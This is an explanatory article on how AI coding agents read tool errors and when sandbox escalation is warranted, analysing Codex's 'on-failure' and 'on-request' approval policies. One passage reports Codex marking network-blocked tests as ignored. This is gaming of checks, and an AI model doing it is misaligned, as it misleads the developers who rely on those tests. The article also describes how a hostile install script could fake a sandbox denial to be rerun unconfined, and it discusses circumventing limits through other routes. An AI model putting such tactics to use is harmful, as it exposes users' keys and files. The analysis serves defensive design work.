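# How AI agents should handle tool errors, and when they should be given more access

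## What a failed command can and cannot tell an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act. Coding agents, a common kind, read and edit files, run programs in a terminal and fetch things from the internet, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Many of their commands fail, often for ordinary reasons such as a misspelled file name, a missing library or a server that is briefly down. But agents usually work under restrictions, and sometimes a restriction is what stopped the command. More access would help only in those cases. After each error, a person or a program must choose whether to correct the command, wait, ask someone, or try again with more access. The right choice depends on the cause of the failure, and the agent has only indirect evidence of the cause.

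### How a command runs

The model only produces text, so a surrounding program called the harness runs commands for it. When the model requests a command, the harness checks the request against its approval policy, which specifies the actions that need approval before they run. The harness then starts the command, usually inside a sandbox, which limits what the command may read, write or reach over the network. The operating system enforces these limits, sometimes together with a proxy that all network traffic must pass through. When the command ends, the harness adds a number called the exit code and any text the command printed to the model's conversation. The model reads both and proposes its next step.

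OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. It also says that every program a command starts inherits the same limits. If a package manager starts a compiler and the compiler starts a script, the script is still inside the sandbox, so an error can appear several programs away from where the limit took effect.

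Much of the information about a failure is lost before it reaches the agent. According to GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the manual for the Bash command shell, exit code 0 means success and any other value up to 255 means failure. Programs could use these values to distinguish many kinds of error, but they use few of them. For example, if the operating system refuses to open a file, it returns a specific error number to the program, which prints "Permission denied" and exits with code 1. Red Hat's *Bash exit codes with special meanings* lists code 1 as a catch-all and gives division by zero as its example. If a build script started the program, the script may hide even the printed message, so the model sees only that the build failed.

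### Three kinds of failure, and a refusal

An ordinary failure is an error that more access would not fix. For example, an agent might fail to save a settings file because the folder does not exist. Bugs, wrong arguments and server outages are also ordinary failures.

If the file belongs to the system administrator and the agent's account has no right to change it, the result is a permission failure. This kind of failure happens when the account or credential (a password, key or token that proves who is asking) lacks the rights the command needs. Leaving the sandbox would not help, since the same account would get the same error outside.

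In a confinement failure, the account has the necessary permission, but the sandbox blocks the command. For example, the user who started the agent might own the settings file, while the sandbox makes its folder read-only. The command would succeed if the same account ran it outside the sandbox.

A reviewer denial means that a person, or a second model acting as reviewer, looked at a particular command and refused to let it run. A fixed rule that blocks every command beginning with a certain word is not a reviewer denial, because nobody considered the specific action. After a reviewer denial, there is no technical fault to diagnose. Rewording the command until it gets through would defeat the purpose of having a reviewer, so the agent should find another way to do the task within the limits, or stop and ask.

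Under these definitions, a failure is a confinement failure if the same command would work outside the sandbox. The only conclusive test is to run the command there, which means taking the risk before knowing whether it was necessary. With any safer method, the agent has to infer the cause from the symptoms.

In security, running an action with more access than before is called escalation. People who build agents also use the word in its customer-service sense, for stopping and passing a question up to a person to decide. The two meanings are nearly opposite, since an agent that escalates in the security sense may be acting with fewer limits and without anyone deciding. From here on, "escalation" has only the security sense, and passing a question to a person is called "asking the user".

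### What the common signals suggest

The meanings in the table below come from standard references. GNU's *Error Codes* defines the error numbers that programs receive from Unix-like operating systems, and the Bash and Red Hat pages cover exit codes. The IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the internet standard for communication between browsers and servers, covers web requests, and *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) specifies code 429. DNS, the Domain Name System, turns a host name into a numeric address. All the responses in the last column use only the access the agent already has.

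| Signal | Meaning | What it suggests | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EACCES, "Permission denied" | The file's permissions do not allow the attempt | Permission failure, or the wrong path | Check the path and the file's owner; if both are right, ask the user |
| EPERM, "Operation not permitted" | Only the owner or a specially privileged process may do this | Permission failure, or a sandbox that removes privileges | Look for a way that needs no privilege, such as installing into the project folder |
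| EROFS, "Read-only file system" | The command tried to change something on a read-only file system | Often a confinement failure, if there is a sandbox | Check the path; write inside the project folder |
| Exit code 1 | General error | Nothing by itself | Read the printed text |
| Exit code 2 | Incorrect usage of a command built into Bash | Ordinary failure | Correct the options or arguments |
| Exit code 126 | Bash found the file but could not execute it | Not a program, or a permission failure | Check the path and the file's type and permissions |
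| Exit code 127 | Bash did not find the command | Typing error, missing program or wrong search path | Correct the name; check whether the program is there |
| Exit code 128+n | Signal n ended the command (130 is Control-C, 137 a forced kill) | Someone interrupted it, or it hit a limit on time or memory | After 130, ask the user; after 137, try a smaller job |
| HTTP 401 | The request lacked valid credentials | Permission failure | Check that the command sent the intended credential; ask the user to renew it |
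| HTTP 403 | The server understood the request and refused it | Permission failure, confinement failure or some other rule | Read the response text; do not repeat the request unchanged |
| HTTP 404 | The server found nothing there, or will not disclose it | Usually an ordinary failure | Check the address |
| HTTP 429 | Too many requests | Ordinary failure | Wait for the time in the Retry-After header, if there is one |
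| HTTP 5xx | Error on the server's side | Ordinary failure | Wait, retry a few times, then report the outage |
| DNS failure | The lookup produced no address for the host name | Typing error, outage or confinement failure | Check the spelling, then test a host known to exist |
| Timeout | No reply within the limit | Slow server, outage, or a firewall that drops traffic | Check whether the action took effect, then retry once |

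Several of these signals are ambiguous even outside a sandbox, and none was designed to report on one. OpenBSD's *intro, errno*, a manual page for another Unix-like system, warns that some system calls "overload the meanings" of error numbers, so a programmer must interpret each number according to the call that produced it. Exit codes vary even more because each program can choose its own. A 2 from a built-in Bash command means incorrect usage, but the *Exit code* page for curl, a widely used download program, lists 2 as a failure to initialise. The same page lists 22 for web errors of 400 and above, but curl returns it only when run with the option `--fail`. Without that option, curl can report success after downloading a 403 error page, and the agent may not discover the problem until later, when the archive will not unpack.

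Agents should be especially careful when interpreting a 403. The IETF advises clients not to repeat the request automatically with the same credentials. It allows them to try different ones, but notes that the refusal may have nothing to do with credentials. *403 Forbidden*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, states that authenticating again makes no difference. If the agent is in a sandbox, the 403 may not have come from the server at all. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a restricted test environment in which agents meet every limit as a plain system error. The proxy answers requests to blocked domains with a 403 and no explanation. A connection that tries to bypass the proxy gets "connection refused", which GNU describes as typically a sign that the remote machine is not running the service. Writes outside the permitted folders produce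 EROFS, and privileged operations produce EPERM. An agent that mistakes the proxy's 403 for a credential problem may look for a stronger credential, which could not fix the error and might do harm elsewhere.

Conversely, an access problem can look like an ordinary error. The IETF lets a server answer 404 instead of 403 to hide that something exists, so an agent with the correct address but insufficient permissions may get "not found". Nottingham and Fielding note that a server under attack, or flooded by a single client, may drop connections instead of sending 429, the rate-limit response, and to the agent this looks like a network fault. A timeout does not establish that the action failed. The server may have completed a payment or a database change before the reply was lost, so retrying without checking could repeat it.

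Better error messages would remove some of this guesswork. The IETF's HTTP standard lets a server explain a 403 error in the response text, and OAuth, a common system for granting programs access to accounts, has an error that can name the missing permission. A harness can also try to recognise sandbox errors by rule, as Codex did under one approval policy, but rules can't recover details that an earlier program discarded.

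### An install that could not resolve its host

Suppose an agent needs a software package and tries to download it with curl, following the project's instructions. The command fails with exit code 6 and the message "Could not resolve host", followed by the host's name. The download could not start because the computer failed to get the host's address from a DNS server.

Curl returns code 6 when it can't resolve a host name. A typo in the host name can cause this, as can a DNS server outage or a sandbox that stops the DNS query from leaving the machine. A typo in a package name would not, because the host would still resolve and the server would probably return a 404. The curl page lists a wrong name, a misbehaving DNS server and a misconfigured system as possible causes of code 6, but it doesn't mention sandboxes.

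Linux programs look up names through a function called getaddrinfo, which returns separate codes for a temporary failure of the name server and for an unknown name, according to Karlosoft's *Manual of getaddrinfo(3) (v2.34)*, a copy of the Linux manual page. The GNU C library, the basic software layer beneath most Linux programs, turns these codes into the messages "Temporary failure in name resolution" and "Name or service not known", as Sourceware's list of messages shows. This distinction could help an agent tell a mistyped name from a dead network, but curl doesn't pass it on. In *"Could not resolve host" error only on the multi interface*, a post to the project's mailing list, Karpov (2023) explained that curl works with several interchangeable lookup libraries, which do not supply the same error information. He had proposed an option to pass on the underlying code, and the project rejected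 it for that reason.

Even the operating system's own distinction has been unreliable. In a bug report to Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux for businesses, a tester looked up a host successfully, added a firewall rule that rejected DNS traffic, and looked up the same host again. The second lookup failed with "Name or service not known", the same error a misspelled name would have produced. Red Hat later changed the lookup function so that an unreachable DNS server or a timed-out query gives the temporary error. Newer systems therefore return different errors for a misspelled name and a blocked network, but a blocked network still gives the same error as an outage. Trying again later won't help an agent whose sandbox still blocks the network.

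A few cheap checks do better than the message. None needs more access.

| Check | Typing error | Outage of the local network or DNS | Sandbox without network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the host name with the package's documentation | Differs | Matches | Matches |
| Look up a host known to exist | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Read the harness's sandbox settings | Network on | Network on | Network off |
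| Retry after a few minutes | Fails | Often works | Fails |

Reading the settings is the most informative of these, and it may take no extra steps, because a harness can include its limits in the model's initial instructions. The lookup test is less reliable than it seems. Many sandboxes allow only a list of approved hosts, so a successful lookup of a famous host does not prove that the other host isn't blocked. A failed lookup can also mislead. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code in which all traffic must go through a proxy outside the sandbox. In such a design, a direct lookup may fail even for a host that the proxy would allow. A small request sent by the same route as the failed one is a better test.

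Some outages have no obvious cause. In *Curl Error 6*, Stenberg (2025) replied to a user with two Raspberry Pi computers on the same local network, only one of which could resolve a certain host. Restarting the faulty one fixed the problem. An agent on that machine could have had unlimited access and still failed, and comparing the two machines would have made a sandbox or firewall look like a very plausible cause.

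Once the cause is clear, the response is mostly obvious. The agent corrects a misspelled name and waits out an outage. If the sandbox caused the failure, the agent should look for another way to do the task within the limits before anyone discusses escalation. If the sandbox has no network access, that might be a copy of the package already on the disk. A sandbox with a list of approved hosts allows more options. Davidovich and colleagues blocked CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistical language R, but an agent could install the same packages from conda-forge, an archive on the approved list. Sending the blocked download through an unrelated approved service would be circumvention, because it reaches the blocked result by a route that the limit exists to close. If there is no permitted alternative, the agent asks the user.

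### Why the two mistakes are unequal

An agent can mistake a confinement failure for an ordinary one, or mistake an ordinary failure for confinement and escalate. The case for preferring one error over the other goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey of computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It set out the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone suspects misuse.

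Least privilege allows an agent to be given more access when its job requires it. If the job needs the network, then network access belongs in the minimum set of permissions, and when a command fails because the agent's confinement blocks that access, the failure is evidence that the set was too small. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. But least privilege does rule out granting access just because a command failed, without any reason to think that the command lacked that access.

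Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is even more relevant to the choice. They recommended that a system refuse access unless something explicitly permits it, because a mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly. If a system allows access unless a rule excludes it, a mistake tends to let something through, and it may go unnoticed because everything appears to work.

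If an agent doesn't recognize that its confinement caused a failure, a person can notice the mistake. The agent spends time and money trying variations, then reports that it could not install the package. This is annoying, and can be expensive on a long task, but a person can see what happened and widen the access. It can also be unsafe if the agent's variations start to circumvent its limits. A needless escalation can leave no such trace. The command and every program it starts run without the limits. Anthropic's account of its sandbox indicates what this exposes: the keys that let the user log in to other machines, sensitive system files, and an open connection through which hostile code could send data out or bring malware in. If the original error was a typo, the extra access doesn't help and the command fails again.

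A failed command may reveal only the first of several errors. This is especially dangerous when installing packages, because many packages run their own code during installation. If the sandbox blocks the network and the agent has also misspelled the package's name, the only visible error is the failed lookup. The agent correctly blames the sandbox and asks for more access. If the request is granted and an attacker has registered the misspelled name, which is a known trick, the command succeeds and runs the attacker's code within reach of the user's keys. The agent should therefore check the whole command again before asking for more access, even when it is right about the sandbox.

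Let *p* be the probability that more access would make the command work, *V* the value of having it work now, and *L* the expected loss from running it outside the sandbox (the chance of harm multiplied by its size). Escalation is worthwhile only if *pV* is greater than *L*. The user bears *L* whether or not the diagnosis was right. For an ordinary failure, such as a missing comma, *p* is zero, so escalation isn't worthwhile however large *V* is. *L* may well be tiny for any single command, but a harness that escalates after every failure exposes the user to it every time, including when more access could not have helped.

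Asking the user about every failure can also lead to what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Quick checks are valuable because they also avoid unnecessary prompts. Reading the sandbox settings takes seconds, and if they show that network access is on for that host, the agent can go back to checking its spelling without asking the user.

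## Codex's "on-failure" policy: guessing that the sandbox caused the error

An agent with time to investigate an error can read its sandbox settings and try a second host. Codex once used a much quicker method. Under an approval policy called "on-failure", the harness ran every command in the sandbox without asking the user. If a command failed and a short function in the harness attributed the failure to the sandbox, the harness asked the user to approve a second run without the sandbox. The function at first used only the exit code, and later also used the printed output.

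### Run first, ask after a failure

The policy was defined for a sandbox that has no network access and allows writes only to certain folders, according to *chore(core) Deprecate approval_policy* (Hurd, 2026), the pull request (a proposed code change) that later marked the policy as obsolete. *OpenAI Codex CLI* (Agent Safehouse, 2026), an outside analysis of the source code, describes the sandbox on macOS, where Codex uses the operating system's built-in sandbox, Seatbelt. Codex's rules forbid everything by default, with a list of exceptions. A command may write to the project folder and to temporary folders, but not to the project's `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history and scripts that it runs automatically. The restriction stops an agent from planting a script there that would later run outside the sandbox. It also makes an ordinary `git commit`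 fail, even though the user owns the folder, so a coding agent is likely to meet this confinement failure sooner or later.

OpenAI's *chore: refactor handle_function_call() into smaller functions*, pull request #965, shows that when a command failed, the harness displayed the error and the prompt "command failed; retry without sandbox?" If the user said yes, the harness reran the whole command with the sandbox off and did not check the approval policy again. In that version of the code, every policy except "never", which rules out all prompts, could trigger this prompt.

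The approach had advantages. Commands that worked in the sandbox ran without interrupting anyone. The model didn't need to know that a sandbox existed, because the harness detected failures, and a person still had to approve any command before it ran outside the sandbox.

But approval removed all of the sandbox's restrictions. A command that needed to write one file in the user's home folder would then run with full network access and permission to change anything the user could change. Under the principle of least privilege, it would get access only to that file. The second run also started from the beginning, so a script that added a line to a settings file and then failed to download something would add the line twice.

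The code also treated a one-time approval the same as an approval for the whole session. In both cases, it saved the command as pre-approved, and later runs of the same command skipped the sandbox without a prompt. A developer had written "Isn't this a bug?" in a note beside that line.

When the function was wrong, even a careful user could not fully correct the mistake by saying no, because the harness then sent the model only the text "exec command rejected by user". Suppose a test failed because of a missing comma, and the user declined because they saw that the sandbox had nothing to do with it. The model would never receive the error message that mentioned the comma. It should fix the code and run exactly the same command again, but the rejection would look like a reviewer denial, which is a reason to give up on the command.

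### The exit-code rule

The function is called `is_likely_sandbox_denied`. OpenAI's pull request #4874, *bug: sandbox denied error logs*, replaced one version of it with another, so it contains both versions.

The older version, the exit-code rule, depended on whether the command had run in a sandbox and on its exit code. The harness called it only when the exit code was not 0, and it ignored commands that ran without a sandbox. Otherwise, it attributed the failure to the sandbox unless the code was 127 (command not found). A comment also listed code 2 among the well-known codes that do not come from a sandbox, but the program tested only for 127.

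The developers knew this was a guess. In a comment above the function, they wrote "We don't have a fully deterministic way to tell" and gave an example. The zsh shell may run the user's startup file, `.zshrc`, before it runs a command. That file might cause an error, while the command itself succeeds or fails for unrelated reasons. The harness receives only one exit code and one stream of text for both.

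The same comment described the check as conservative. It was conservative in that it rarely missed a confinement failure, but needless escalation is the more serious mistake, and the exit-code rule made that a constant risk. The search program `grep` exits with 1 when it finds no match, and the comparison program `diff` does the same when two files differ. Neither result is an error, yet under this rule either could lead to an offer to run the command without a sandbox. Failing tests and compiler errors had the same effect, and a coding agent spends much of its time running tests that fail until it has fixed the code.

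### The phrase rule

The newer version looks for signs of a sandbox in what the command printed. This phrase rule has five steps:

1. If the command ran without a sandbox, or exited with 0, the answer is no.
2. If the exit code is 2, 126 or 127, the answer is no.
3. If the output contains "operation not permitted", "permission denied", "read-only file system", "seccomp", "sandbox" or "landlock", in capitals or not, the answer is yes.
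4. If the command ran in the Linux sandbox and its exit code shows that a signal called SIGSYS ended it, the answer is yes.
5. Otherwise the answer is no.

The first three phrases are the usual printed forms of the error numbers EPERM, EACCES and EROFS. Seccomp and Landlock are parts of the Linux kernel that can confine a program. Seccomp filters system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, and Landlock restricts which files a program may use, among other things. When a program makes a forbidden system call, a seccomp filter can end it with the signal SIGSYS. The exit code is then usually 159 (128 plus 31, the signal's number on most Linux machines). This exit code is the best evidence the function checks for, since little else sends SIGSYS. But a filter can also return an error to the program, which then prints whatever message its author chose.

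The most important change is in the last step. The exit-code rule treated an unexplained failure as caused by the sandbox, while the phrase rule requires some positive sign that the sandbox was the cause before Codex offers more access. That is much closer to the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

The function now handles both common cases correctly. When Git cannot write to `.git`, it prints "Operation not permitted" and exits with 128, so the third step returns yes. When a compiler finds a missing comma, it prints the line number and exits with 1, and the function reaches the end without finding a match. The pull request also improved what the user sees before deciding. Previously, the harness showed only the command's error stream, which can be empty if a program prints its errors as normal output. Now it shows the combined output, cutting the middle if it exceeds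 two kilobytes, or the exit code if the command printed nothing.

OpenAI added six tests of the new function. They cover a silent failure with code 1, a command that the shell could not find, a failure without a sandbox, a kill by SIGSYS, and two sandbox errors whose output contains one of the phrases. None covers an ordinary failure inside the sandbox whose output happens to contain one of the phrases, which the function could mistake for a sandbox error.

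### Trying the rules on examples

The table gives each rule's answer to the question "did the sandbox cause this?"

| What happened in the sandbox | Actual cause | Exit-code rule | Phrase rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git commit` cannot write to `.git`, prints "Operation not permitted", exits 128 | Sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| `make` stops after a "Read-only file system" error, exits 2 | Sandbox | Yes | **No** |
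| curl cannot resolve a host because the network is off, exits 6 | Sandbox | Yes | **No** |
| A script hides a blocked write and exits 0 | Sandbox | **No** | **No** |
| `grep` finds no match, exits 1 | Nothing is wrong | **Yes** | No |
| A unit test fails because of a bug, prints "permission denied", exits 1 | Ordinary failure | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| `cat` cannot read an administrator's file, prints "Permission denied", exits 1 | Permission failure | **Yes** | **Yes** |

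Wrong answers are in bold. `make` builds software by running other programs, and GNU's version exits with 2 when one of them fails. The compiler may have printed "Read-only file system", but the phrase rule discards code 2 before checking any text. It treats every 2 as Bash's code for a misused built-in command, whichever program returned it. Discarding 126, Bash's code for a file it could not execute, is easier to defend because the sandbox is an unlikely cause. Agent Safehouse's analysis shows that Codex's macOS rules let commands start other programs.

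The curl failure is a more serious miss, because the policy existed partly to handle failures like it. The sandbox has no network access, and a comment in pull request #965 gives installing a dependency over the network as a typical reason for running a command outside it. But none of the six phrases appears in "Could not resolve host". The rule may work better when a program connects to a numeric address, if the program prints the operating system's own error. *koda-sandbox 0.3.0*, from another harness, also searches error text for signs of a block, and a comment in its code notes that network denials don't reliably show up in that text.

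A script can hide a failure. If an installer tries to copy a file to a protected folder, discards the error message and carries on, it exits with 0, and no rule based on exit codes will detect the failure. The agent learns of it later, when something else can't find the file.

The false alarms come from text that has nothing to do with the sandbox. Suppose a developer writes a test to check that visitors without an account see the words "permission denied". The test fails because of a bug, the test program prints the expected words, and the phrase rule flags a sandbox problem. The word "sandbox" is even worse because payment companies use it for their test systems, and any failing test of a payment page might print it. In the `cat` example, the words do describe a refusal, but it is a permission failure that running the command outside the sandbox would not fix.

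When the harness misses a confinement failure, the agent may treat it as a bug and "fix" something that works. In pull request #879, Michael Bolin, a Codex developer, described using Codex to work on Codex's own code. Two tests needed to start a local web server, and the sandbox correctly denied them network access. Codex sometimes responded by marking the tests as ignored. If Bolin hadn't been paying attention, that change could have entered the shared code and disabled the tests for everyone. Bolin then had the harness set an environment variable (a named value that every program it starts can read) called `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED`. A program can check this variable to find out that it has no network access, instead of inferring it from an error.

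### How many alarms would be right

When a rule looks for something rare, about half of its alarms can be false even if the rule is fairly accurate. OpenAI has not published error rates for either version of the function, so the numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose 1,000 of a coding agent's commands fail, 50 of them because of the sandbox. The rule correctly flags 90% of those 50 (45 commands) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 (about 48). The user sees about 93 prompts, a little under half of them for failures the sandbox caused. If the harness asked after every failure, the user would see 1,000 prompts, and only 5% would be for failures the sandbox caused.

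Let *b* be the share of failures that the sandbox causes, *c* the share of those that the rule flags, and *f* the share of other failures that it flags. The share of flagged failures that the sandbox caused is then *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Changing one number at a time shows how much each one affects this share.

| Invented case | Caused by the sandbox | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Prompts per 1,000 failures | Prompts that are right |
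|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 90% | 5% | 93 | 49% |
| The rule catches everything | 5% | 100% | 5% | 98 | 51% |
| Fewer false flags | 5% | 90% | 1% | 55 | 83% |
| Sandbox failures are rarer | 1% | 90% | 5% | 59 | 15% |
| Sandbox failures are common | 20% | 90% | 5% | 220 | 82% |
| Ask after every failure | 5% | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 5% |

Cutting false flags helps far more than catching the last few confinement failures, because ordinary failures are so much more numerous. The exit-code rule is close to the bottom row. If 100 of the 950 other failures were commands that the shell could not find, the rule would still flag 900 failures, and fewer than 6% of those flags would be correct.

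These shares are upper bounds on *p* in the earlier condition for escalation, that *pV* must exceed *L*. If the harness asks after every failure, *p* is at most 0.05, so having the command work now must be worth at least 20 times the expected loss from running it unconfined. In the starting case *p* is at most 0.49, so the threshold can be as low as a little over twice the loss. The real *p* is somewhat lower in both cases because the command may hit a second error once the first is resolved. False alarms also add to approval fatigue, which makes users review requests caused by real sandbox denials less carefully.

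### Denials that an attacker can fake

The averages above hold only if nobody is deliberately trying to make Codex attribute an error to the sandbox. But the phrase rule searches everything a command prints, and much of that text may come from strangers, because an agent downloads packages and runs their installation scripts, as well as tests from other people's code.

Suppose an attacker publishes a package whose installation script prints "Operation not permitted" and exits with 1. The sandbox has blocked nothing, but the phrase rule matches, so the harness shows the user the attacker's text as the error and offers to run the same script without a sandbox. If the user agrees, the script gets access to the user's files, keys and network connection without exploiting any flaw in the sandbox. Searching only the error stream wouldn't help, since a script can print to either stream. The exit-code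 rule was even easier to fool, because almost any non-zero exit code would trigger it and the script didn't have to print anything.

The script can detect whether it is running in the sandbox. According to Agent Safehouse, Codex sets a variable called `CODEX_SANDBOX` to "seatbelt" for commands that it confines on macOS. This helps legitimate programs for the same reason that Bolin's variable does. But a hostile script could read the variable, fail on purpose inside the sandbox, and then install the package normally on the second run while also copying the user's keys. The successful retry would look to the user like proof that the sandbox had caused the first failure.

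Even a rule with almost no false alarms on ordinary work would have this weakness if it took its evidence from the command's own output, because an attacker could still trigger the rule at will.

### The operating system's own record

When a sandbox blocks an action, the operating system can record the denial in a log that the blocked program can't control. OpenAI built a macOS debugging tool that uses this kind of log. *Agent IDE* (2025), a copy of the Codex repository, dates the tool to November 2025. When a developer runs a command through the tool with the `--log-denials` option, it monitors the system log, tracks every process the command starts, and lists the denials for those processes.

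In the sample output in OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)*, a command tries to create `foo.txt` in the user's home folder. Bash prints "Operation not permitted", and the tool lists four denials. Two are for writes to the terminal, one is for a request for a system setting, and the last, the only one that explains the failure, is for creating `foo.txt`. The other three seem to be for things Bash attempts as it starts. If so, they would also be logged when a command failed because of a missing comma. A harness that offered a retry after any logged denial could therefore be almost as indiscriminate as the exit-code rule. To avoid this, it would have to check that the denied file matches the one in the error message.

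The tool's author called the technique "best-effort" because the log may drop entries and the process tracking can miss very short-lived programs. Seatbelt causes part of the difficulty. According to a comment in the code of *nono 0.63.0*, another sandboxing tool, Seatbelt does not report denials to the program that supervises the sandbox, so nono also has to recover them from the system's logs.

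Linux can keep a more precise record. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), part of the Linux kernel's documentation, gives the example of a program that may write only to `/tmp` but tries to write to `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts. The log entry includes the file, the kind of access that was refused and the specific Landlock sandbox that refused it. The program is running as the administrator, who can normally change this file, but it gets back the error EACCES. From the error alone, this looks like a permission failure, but the log shows that it is a confinement failure. This log, too, contains an incidental entry, for a blocked write to the terminal.

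Landlock also counts the denials in each sandbox and reports the total when the sandbox closes. A denial doesn't prove that Landlock caused the failure, since it may be incidental. A total of zero may be the most useful thing in the log, because it rules out Landlock as the cause, except when the denial came from certain speculative checks that the count leaves out. In these checks, a program tests whether it has a permission without using it.

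A harness would have difficulty using this log. The system may silently drop records when the log's queue is full, and administrators or sandboxed programs' own settings can turn off some of the logging. Reading the log requires elevated privileges, and the log covers every Landlock sandbox on the machine. Salaün states that the logs are not designed for monitoring a single sandbox without such privileges. Running the harness as administrator to diagnose errors would violate least privilege by giving it far more access than its job requires.

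For Codex, the Landlock log might contain nothing relevant. According to its *linux sandbox* documentation, Codex now restricts files on Linux by default with Bubblewrap, a tool that gives each command a private view of the disk. Writing to a folder that is read-only in this view produces a plain "Read-only file system" error and no Landlock record. Codex restricts the network with seccomp, which Landlock's log doesn't cover either, so an empty log would be weak evidence that the sandbox didn't cause the error.

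A log can expose the simplest fake, because a script that only prints "Operation not permitted" does not create an entry. But a hostile script can cause a real denial by trying to write to a forbidden file. The log would then correctly show that the sandbox blocked the script, without showing that the user's task needed the write.

### Deprecation, and what Codex does now

OpenAI deprecated the on-failure policy on 12 February 2026 in pull request #11631. Hurd said this was because the company wanted to simplify its sandbox settings and focus on fewer of them, and because on-failure generally "performs worse" than "on-request", the policy under which the agent asks for access and gives a reason. The pull request contains no figures and doesn't define performance, so "worse" could mean fewer finished tasks, more needless prompts or something else. The weaknesses of the detection function would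 explain a worse result, but OpenAI did not say they were the cause.

From then on, anyone who used "on-failure" saw a warning that recommended "on-request" if a person was present and "never" otherwise. OpenAI removed "on-failure" in a test release on 24 June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0-alpha.11* (2026). The setting then accepted only "on-request", "never" and "untrusted", which asks before running any command outside a trusted set. OpenAI has since retired "untrusted" too (*Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*).

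Agent Safehouse analysed the code on the day of the deprecation and found the detection function still in use, though a positive result had less effect than before. In an earlier change, pull request #5525 (*fix: approval issue*), OpenAI had stopped the harness from offering to retry a shell command outside the sandbox under "on-request", as was already the case under "never". Instead, the harness returned a short message to the model, based on the command's output. It could still offer a retry outside the sandbox under "on-request" for file edits made through Codex's own patch tool.

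Codex now keeps better records of file denials. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), a page that tracks one Codex developer's work, reproduces the description of a change from 30 July 2026 (#36207). Codex now records each file denial in a standard form, with the type of sandbox, a reason, sometimes a path, and a short piece of the output. The change did not alter what happens after a denial. Its tests still cover SIGSYS and path extraction, which suggests that Codex continues to infer the cause of file errors from symptoms.

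Codex often no longer has to guess whether the sandbox caused a network error. It can send a command's traffic through a proxy, which decides what to block and so can report a block as a fact. Navigara also lists a change from 22 July that lets a proxy on another machine send the process and destination to the harness and receive an answer of allow, deny or ask. *Codex Source Dive (V)*, an outside reading of the code, describes how the harness turns a blocked connection into a clear message for the model or information for whoever reviews the request. An agent whose download fails can then learn that the proxy refused the host, whereas the phrase rule would have found no match in "Could not resolve host".

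Guessing from error text is much less risky when the guess only informs the model. A false alarm can still waste time or lead the agent to request access it doesn't need, but it doesn't by itself trigger an offer to the user to remove the sandbox. koda-sandbox's developers also use the guess this way. Their harness adds a note to the output when it finds signs of a block, and they describe a mistaken note as "just a hint to the model, not a hard error".

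## Codex's "on-request" policy: the agent asks for access and gives a reason

Under the "on-request" policy, the agent judges whether the sandbox stopped a command, which a short function did under "on-failure". The harness runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output to the model. If the model thinks the sandbox stopped an important command, it submits the command again and asks to run it outside the sandbox. The user approves or refuses, unless they have handed that decision to a second model.

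OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends the on-request policy for any folder under version control, and the same kind of sandbox as before, with no network access.

A model can use evidence that matching against a list of phrases would miss. When a unit test prints "permission denied", for example, the model can see that the test was checking for those words. It can also run a quick second test before it asks for access. But the same model is trying to finish the task, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this creates pressure to "treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle".

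### What a request contains

Suppose the agent is building a small program in the language Rust. It runs `cargo build`, which downloads the program's dependencies and compiles everything, and the download fails. A request to run the command outside the sandbox might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `cargo build` | Runs again from the beginning |
| `sandbox_permissions` | "require_escalated" | Asks to run the command outside the sandbox |
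| `justification` | "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?" | Gives the user a question to answer |
| `prefix_rule` (optional) | `["cargo", "build"]` | Proposes a lasting rule for commands that begin with these words |

*Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics* (Cunningham, 2026) defines three values for `sandbox_permissions`. The default doesn't change the sandbox. With `require_escalated`, the agent asks to run the command outside the sandbox. The third value keeps the command in the sandbox but adds some permission for that command only. In the March 2026 code, the harness rejected any value except the default unless the approval policy was on-request.

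The justification matters a lot because OpenAI tells the model not to message the user before making the request. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists what the harness sends to the app that displays the prompt. The list includes the command, the folder, the reason and any proposed rule, but has no field for the error that led to the request. The user may be able to scroll up to the failed run, but under on-failure the harness showed the error with the prompt.

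The agent's stated reason can also fail to match the access it requests. Chen (2026), in *feat: add experimental additionalPermissions*, includes a sample request from a developer's test in which the agent's question is about creating an empty file in the user's home folder, but the permission field lists network access and no file access. A user who approved the request after reading only the question would grant network access the command didn't need, and the command would presumably still fail. The permission field was experimental, so an app that had not opted in would have shown the question without it.

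### When the agent should ask

OpenAI's instructions to the model set two conditions for requesting access (Hurd, 2026, *fix(core) Request Rule guidance tweak*). The command must be important to solving the user's query, and it must have failed because of sandboxing.

The first condition screens out failures that don't matter. If a tool can't reach its maker's server to check for updates but still does its job, the agent has no reason to ask for access. The second condition requires the model to diagnose the failure from the error text and what it knows about the sandbox.

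Neither condition requires the agent to look for a permitted alternative first. One example in the instructions of when to ask is running tests that write to `/var`, a system folder, but many test programs can write elsewhere if given a different path.

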